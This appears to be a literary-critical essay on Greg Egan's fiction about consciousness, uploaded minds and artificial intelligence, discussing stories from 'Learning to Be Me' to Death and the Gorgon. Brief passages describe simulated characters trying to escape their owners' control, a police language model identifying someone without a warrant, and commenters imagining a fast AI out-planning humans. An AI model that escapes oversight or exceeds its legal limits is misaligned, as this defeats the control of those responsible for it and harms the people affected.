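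It is also unclear whether Luke is conscious when he runs at night. Letson calls the state "functional but not normally conscious", which leaves room for another kind of consciousness. Running a familiar route is weak evidence of awareness, because people drive home while thinking about something else and arrive with no memory of the road. Getting past an obstacle that someone designed the previous afternoon is much better evidence, because it requires attending to something new and comparing plans, which people do not ordinarily manage without awareness. Some real sleepwalkers also have experiences during their episodes. Delphine Oudiette and colleagues reported in 2009 that about seven in ten of the adults they studied with sleepwalking or night terrors remembered something dreamlike from at least one episode.

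If the sleeper is conscious, that affects what Luke may do about him. A sleeper who exists only under the drug has a strong reason to stop Luke from quitting, and Luke created him mainly to get more done. Houghton says that Luke eventually finds a clever way to put the addiction to use, and Letson calls the solution characteristic of Egan, but neither reveals what it is. Houghton complains that Luke should have gone to a professional instead of relying on himself. Besides being prudent, this would have let a doctor talk to both Luke and the sleeper.

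A conscious sleeper like Luke would also be a problem for the view of Jesse's neighbours, who demand that a person be aware for nearly all of every twenty-four hours. Luke's brain might meet that standard, yet he would wake each morning with no idea what he had been doing. He would have lost touch with himself in a way that Jesse has not, since Jesse remembers everything important on either side of the gap in his awareness.

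### Other people's fathers

In "Solidity", Omar's mind works normally, but one day at high school he finds that his classroom, his teacher and the other students are all unfamiliar. When he gets home, the house is different and his family has gone. The same thing is happening to everyone on Earth. Any object or person that nobody is watching may turn into a slightly different one, and even the colour of a person's underwear can change. Short SF Reviews' *Solidity by Greg Egan* (2022) says that looking away for a few seconds is enough. Omar joins up with Rafiq, a man who resembles his father and who, as Burnham notes, had the same house and store. They stay together by keeping their eyes on each other.

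Short SF Reviews and Personal Anthology's *'Solidity' by Greg Egan* both interpret the people as shifting between parallel worlds. Burnham mentions quantum uncertainty, while Letson stresses that the changes follow rules people can map but that Egan never gives a cause. The explanation matters for Omar because his father no longer exists if he has turned into Rafiq. If people are moving between worlds, his father is alive somewhere and presumably looking after someone else's son.

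According to A Personal Anthology, people stay in place only while someone else constantly observes them. Two people can therefore keep each other in place only while both are awake. If Omar falls asleep, Rafiq can watch him, but nobody is watching Rafiq, so Omar may wake beside a stranger. With three people, one can sleep while the other two watch him and each other. Burnham warns that even constant watching might not be enough, and Short SF Reviews describes people testing whether a video recording can replace a human observer.

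Rafiq is not Omar's father. He has a different past, and his memories don't continue those of the man who brought Omar up. The harder case is a replacement so close that Omar could find no difference. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that love does not transfer to someone else with the same characteristics, or even better ones, because people love the particular person they met. On this view, Omar would have lost something even if the new man had the kindness and terrible jokes he loved in his father.

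Nozick is right about this, because the duplicate, a man exactly like Omar's father, would have lost a son of his own. He loves that boy and sat up with him when he was ill. If he accepted Omar as the same child, he would be giving up the search for his son. He and Omar could comfort each other and even come to love each other, but only as people who had each lost someone, and they would do better to admit that from the start.

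The substitute can still do much of what a father does, such as watching Omar sleep and helping him find food. If people are slipping between worlds, he is also somebody's missing father, and Omar can reasonably hope that a boy elsewhere is being kind to Omar's real father. That gives people a reason to treat strangers well even if they never meet them again.

The changes destroy the ordinary basis of trust. If a shopkeeper gives a customer credit today, either may be dealing tomorrow with someone who took no part in the loan. Letson says that people cope for a time by sharing and bartering, which makes sense because a swap is complete before anyone looks away and a gift needs no one to remember it. Silverwolf, in *Asimov’s, September/October 2022*, found it refreshing that reason and cooperation keep society from breaking down completely. Short SF Reviews describes the story's real subject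 as whether a global crisis produces anarchy or solidarity, and places Egan mostly on the hopeful side.

The interruption is different in each story. Jesse loses awareness for a while, Luke loses control of what he does at night, and Omar keeps both but loses the people who knew him. Omar is in the position that Jesse's parents wrongly believe they are in, facing someone who resembles a person they love but is not that person. He still stays with Rafiq and keeps watch over him, and Jesse's parents could have done the same for the man at their door even though they didn't think he was Jesse.

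## Uploaded and artificial minds in Egan's other fiction

Jesse's parents doubt that one man is who he claims to be. The narrator of "Learning to Be Me" (Egan, 1990) comes to have similar doubts about almost everyone he knows, because most of them have replaced their brains with the jewel, the device Michael and Sian have in "Closer".

### Training the jewel

Everyone in this world, except the members of a few religious sects, grows up with a jewel in the skull. The jewel is a crystal computer containing a neural network, a web of simple switches whose connections determine the output for each input. It sees, hears and feels what the brain does, but it can't move the body. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and, whenever they differ, alters the connections until they match. This works without anyone understanding how a brain works, because the teacher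 only has to keep reducing the difference.

Most people "switch" in their early thirties, before the brain starts to decline. Surgeons rewire the nervous system so that the jewel controls the body, and turn the teacher off. For a week they compare the jewel's signals with the brain's, and never find a difference. Then they throw the brain away and fill the space with a spongy substitute that uses oxygen and glucose but can't think.

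At sixteen the narrator is in love and can't believe that a machine could feel as he does. The teacher monitors only certain critical neurons, so small errors remain, and the narrator decides that these errors must be the difference between love and its imitation. His girlfriend, Eva, asks whether a jewel with half the error rate would be halfway between a machine and a human. People lose thousands of neurons every day anyway. He then argues that consciousness may depend on the chemistry inside neurons, which the jewel doesn't copy at all. This objection is better because it rejects the computational view outright, so a more accurate jewel wouldn't answer it.

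He can't settle the matter by asking people who have switched. He promises his wife, Daphne, that they will have the operation on the same day, then flees the hospital while she goes through with it. She writes that she is exactly the person she has always been and signs herself "Your loving robot wife". A conscious jewel would write that, but so would an unconscious one that had spent decades learning to imitate her.

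Eventually he books the operation, partly because his sense of identity has already survived "such traumas as sleeping and waking". In the title story of the 2023 collection, which doesn't involve computers, the problem is whether a person's identity does survive sleep.

Two months before the operation, he decides to order some apples while shopping on a screen, but his hand moves on to the next item. He can't stop it, cry out or even close his eyes, and he spends the morning trapped inside a body that catches a train to the beach and goes for a swim. There he works out that he is the jewel, and that the teacher has broken down and stopped correcting him. He never controlled the body. The teacher had kept adjusting his wishes to match its actions.

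Within the story, this settles whether a jewel can be conscious, but it makes it more doubtful that a person survives the switch. At fourteen the narrator had decided that his brain and jewel were one person with a spare part, like someone with two kidneys. He now concludes that they were two people all along. That doesn't quite follow, because one person could have become two when the teacher failed, just as the merged self in "Closer" would split if its two rooms stopped matching. But if there were always two, every successful switch kills somebody. During the week of checks before the surgeons discard the brain, it would go on thinking and not notice that it had lost control of the body, because the jewel would do whatever the brain intended.

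### Paul Durham's Copy

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) replaces the slow training with a single scan. The scan produces an upload, called a Copy, that lives in a simulated world while the original walks out of the clinic. The novel opens in June 2045 with Paul Durham waking in what looks like his Sydney apartment and realising, to his horror, that he is the Copy. He runs seventeen times slower than a living brain. The computer computes in detail only what he is looking at, so a painting by Bosch becomes a single grey rectangle once he turns his back on it.

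Most Copies are of very old or dying people, and fifteen per cent of those choose to shut themselves down, usually within hours. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has chosen to shut down. Durham has already made four Copies of himself, and all four quit within fifteen minutes. The fifth finds the emergency menu, straps on a virtual parachute and pulls the lever, which comes away in his hand. In a note inside the pack, the original Durham says he has disabled the exit and trusts that the Copy will accept this "with dignity and equanimity".

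Durham removed the Copy's exit after the scan. The Copy's memories stop at the clinic, so he remembers agreeing to life as a Copy who could leave. By the time Durham took that choice away, the two had separate futures, and only the Copy would have to live with the decision. The Copy still sees how Durham could have passed this off as self-control, since people sometimes bind themselves in advance for good reasons and the Copy remembers volunteering.

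Durham needs a Copy that will stay so he can use it in experiments about time. A simulated mind is a series of states, each a long list of numbers describing the brain and body at one instant. Normally the computer calculates these states in order. Durham makes it jump ten seconds ahead and then fill in the interval backwards, while the Copy counts aloud and notices nothing odd.

In *The Dust Theory*, a question-and-answer page he posted in 2007, Egan admits that the jump is almost certainly impossible. The computer would have to calculate thousands of intermediate states to find the brain's state after ten seconds. It could do this in some obscure code and then produce the ordinary versions in any order, but Egan thought this complication would lose too many readers. He also admits that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy ends up in the same state whatever the order, so he would report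 an unbroken ten seconds even if he had experienced nothing, and his report is no better as evidence than Daphne's letter.

The Dust Theory takes the idea to its limit. If the order of the states makes no difference to the Copy, then perhaps neither do the gaps between them or the distance between the machines that hold them. In that case the states could be scattered through the universe like dust, among unrelated events, and the Copy would still experience his life in the right sequence. Since enough dust contains every possible pattern, every possible conscious being exists, whether or not anybody builds a computer to run it.

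Some readers object to the dust theory on the grounds that a series of states can be conscious only if each one causes the next. Egan replies that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. This is a strong assumption, and the computational view of mind doesn't require it. The usual argument that a person would stay conscious if chips replaced their neurons depends on each chip responding correctly to any signal it might receive, including signals it never actually receives. Scattered dust doesn't respond to anything. A reader can therefore accept that Copies are conscious and still reject the dust theory.

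Egan takes the dust theory "not very seriously", though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His own objection is that the universe is too orderly. Suppose that an observer's surroundings could vary in only a hundred independent yes-or-no ways, none of which affect the observer. There would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible arrangements, and very few of them would obey simple physical laws. If every arrangement exists, almost every observer should see chaos.

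The same odds apply afresh to every second, yet the walls stay where they are, which counts against the answer a believer might give, that somebody has to be among the lucky few. The novel's ending, in which two simulated civilisations struggle over which of them is the primary reality, was Egan's attempt to dramatise his sense that some deeper principle must be at work.

The mathematician Yair Glasner found another flaw in 2009. Durham plans to start a simulated universe in a "Garden-of-Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced. He thinks that anybody who traced their history back to it would know it was their only possible past. But by a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a universe of this kind can have such a state only if some other state has more than one possible past. For example, if there are just four states and one never follows from any state, the four can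 lead to only three, so at least two must lead to the same one. Durham's inhabitants might therefore trace their history back to a state with more than one possible past.

### The cost of making a mind

Egan's biggest regret about *Permutation City* is that its characters let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simple chemistry. Some years after publishing the book, he realised that anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient animals would have to struggle and die before microbes evolved into thinking creatures. Our own ancestors went through the same, but as he says, that doesn't entitle us to inflict it on anyone else.

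In "Crystal Nights" (2008), a software billionaire named Daniel Cliff expects a war between superintelligences and wants one on his side. He uses the fastest computer ever built to evolve crab-like creatures called Phites, repeatedly changing their world to push them towards language and mathematics. Whole species die out in moments. Cliff keeps steering the Phites even after he sees that they grieve for their dead, and eventually he tells one of them that if they don't help him, he will have to destroy them and start again. They find a way to avoid both helping him and being destroyed. The survivors may well be glad to exist, but they can't speak for the species Cliff sacrificed to produce them.

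Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a page of reviews and discussion from the British Science Fiction Association's journal, includes a dispute over whether the Phites could suffer at all. A reader named Abigail argued that pain evolved because a simple animal has no other way to know it is doing badly, whereas a program can just read its score and so doesn't need pain. Others replied that the Phites don't read a score, but live or die by the physics of their world, as we do. The replies are more persuasive. A score is no use to a creature unless something makes the creature stop what it is doing and act, and a state that does this urgently enough is already much like pain. Whether the creature *feels* it is the old question about the jewel. That doubt hardly excuses Cliff, since he recognises the Phites' grief and carries on.

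Another reader in the same discussion thought Cliff was so peculiar that people could dismiss the moral problem as one that only concerns lunatic billionaires. The best counterexample is Egan himself, who is neither a lunatic nor indifferent to suffering, yet wrote a whole novel about artificial evolution without noticing the moral problem.

Somebody could also make a suffering mind by accident. In a January 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, Egan worried that scientists might replace laboratory animals with simulations detailed enough to feel the same pain. The simulation might be only a virtual lizard, and sceptics would be as hard to convince about its pain as they are about a real lizard's. He had recently published *Diaspora* (1997), set in a civilisation that has lived as software for nine hundred years. He had wanted to make that life seem perfectly ordinary, "without the characters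 having to have an existential crisis every five minutes". Its citizens can create a child without parents, but they grow it from a well-tested design rather than breeding millions of failures first.

In *No Intelligence Required* (2015), an essay on three films, Egan considers what people might do with an artificial mind. In Spike Jonze's *Her*, a company sells a fully conscious program, Samantha, as a personal assistant. Nothing in her job requires consciousness, so her makers either failed to notice that she is conscious or made her conscious for no reason. Egan compares the product to a copy of Windows that comes with "a complimentary slave".

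The film avoids the issue. Samantha loves her work, presumably because she was designed to, yet she is also as independent as a well-paid human secretary who could resign. When she and the other programs start to do as they like, neither their owners nor the company objects. Egan finds this morally admirable and quite unbelievable. He prefers the premise of Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, where the robot Ava must convince a visitor that she is conscious or risk being erased. If Samantha's makers had built her to enjoy serving, she would be closer to Douglas Adams's cow that wants to be eaten than to the cat in "Dream Factory".

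Egan writes from the point of view of the owned minds in three linked stories, "Bit Players" (2014), "3-adica" (2018) and "Instantiation" (2019), all included in his 2020 collection. In "Bit Players", Sagreda wakes in a world where gravity pulls sideways, so that the ground is an endless cliff. She quickly works out from the bad physics that she is a minor character in a cheap game. A company has assembled her and the others from the brain scans of many dead people to interact with its customers. She is not an upload, since she was never any one of those people, but she isn't wholly artificial either. The characters must play their parts when customers are around or risk deletion. Cliff's Phites also had to be useful to stay alive, but these characters only have to entertain. In "3-adica", Sagreda crosses from game to game towards a world with an unfamiliar geometry, based on numbers that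 count as close together when a high power of three divides their difference. In "Instantiation", she and her friends try to escape the company's control altogether.

### After the collection

For most of his career Egan has written about conscious software as something possible but distant. In 1998 he was fairly sure that it would exist in his lifetime, though it was still "a very long way" off. In a later interview, quoted in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that people were so far from creating it that they couldn't yet tell realistic prospects from fantasy. The interview probably dates from 2009, since it describes his novel *Zendegi* as due in mid-2010. He also said that his near-future characters usually copy human minds instead of inventing new ones because creating an entirely new kind of intelligence that was happy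 with its place in the world struck him as "an incredibly daunting prospect".

*Death and the Gorgon* (Egan, 2024), his first major story after the collection, follows Beth, a small-town sheriff, and her deputy, Ken, who is testing a police assistant called Sherlock. Sherlock is a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. It is not conscious, and the danger comes from Ken, who treats it as a friend. It trades jokes with him and writes a rap about their partnership. When it identifies an anonymous woman online without a warrant, Ken is indignant at the suggestion that it could have broken the law.

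Beth is investigating the collapse of a vault holding 107 frozen heads. Some belonged to winners of a lottery in which a charity, Optimized Giving, offers dying people a chance to be frozen and revived in paradise. She discovers that the winners earned their places by committing contract killings. To catch the organisers, Ken poses as a dying believer called DarkCardinal, with Sherlock feeding him lines through an implant in his ear. To test his commitment, a recruiter hands him a syringe and says it contains drug-resistant hepatitis. Ken injects himself. The syringe contains only salt water, but Beth later reads the log and finds that Sherlock had told Ken that DarkCardinal would "go ahead and take the injection".

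Sherlock's prediction was probably right, since it had studied how such people talk closely enough to impress a clinical psychologist. But Ken had asked what DarkCardinal would do when he needed to know what to do himself, and a human partner would have seen the difference without being asked. Beth concludes that Sherlock's makers have built some useful tools and should stop pretending it is a colleague. Language models have improved enormously since January 2024, and the story's picture of "statistical tables" with no idea what a film is underrates current ones. Ken's mistake remains much more relevant, because a more capable assistant is easier to trust with the wrong question.

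The story also caricatures longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, through Optimized Giving. Beth compares Optimized Giving's members to a child who thinks she can beat the speed of light by swinging a rope a million miles long, which nobody could control. Takács (2024), in *AI tomorrow, or today?*, recommended the story as an attack on both AI in policing and "strange yet eerily familiar tech cults".

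*Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a reply on the rationalist forum LessWrong by a self-described member of the subculture, calls the caricature recognisable and the rope a real argument, but complains that much of the satire dismisses ideas without refuting them. It seems especially odd to mock people for expecting very powerful AI when Egan's own software citizens in *Diaspora* think 800 times faster than humans and could have won a war against them. The complaint is fair, because the rope is an argument against anyone who claims to be steering the next trillion years, but not against the fear that a dangerous machine might arrive in the next few years.

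Egan doubts that any machine could be godlike. *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) quotes him explaining why by comparing minds to computers. His 1988 Amiga could in principle do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, given enough patience and floppy disks, and he suspects that humans could likewise understand whatever a cleverer being had to tell them. A commenter on the post pointed out that human time is limited. A mind running at 800 times human speed does more than two years of thinking in a day, so its opponents might understand its plan perfectly but far too late to stop it.

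Egan has also kept the idea that a person could live on as software. When Beth asks her husband, Gary, whether he would have his head frozen, he says he would gladly wake up in a robot body or with no body at all, provided he was still himself. But he objects that freezing destroys so much of the brain that a future computer would have to fill the gaps with guesses about a typical man of his background, and he sees no point in paying to create "someone a bit like me".

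Two stories from late 2025 return to machines inside living heads, and neither story appears to feature a conscious machine. "Understudies" is about devices called Cyranos, and Short SF Reviews' *understudies by greg egan* (2025) likens them to having an AI built into the brain. Vince gets one, Jamie refuses, and they end up on opposing teams in a mathematics competition. The reviewer reads the story as an almost exact analogy for what AI may do to jobs. The devices' name suggests a further worry, since Cyrano de Bergerac supplied the words another man used to win Roxane's love, much as Sherlock supplies Ken's words.

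The narrator of "Learning to Be Me" once asked Daphne whether she would still be herself if a machine took over from a part of her brain that a stroke had destroyed. She said "Of course," and he hurried on to the case where machines replace the whole brain. Thirty-five years later, Egan returned to partial replacement in "Spare Parts for the Mind", where the case that had seemed too easy to discuss is hard for Gordon and his family. Gordon has had small implants to treat Alzheimer's disease. Short SF Reviews' *Spare Parts For The Mind by Greg Egan* (2026) describes him getting to know his wife, family and work as a game inventor again, while embarrassing himself with outbursts in public.
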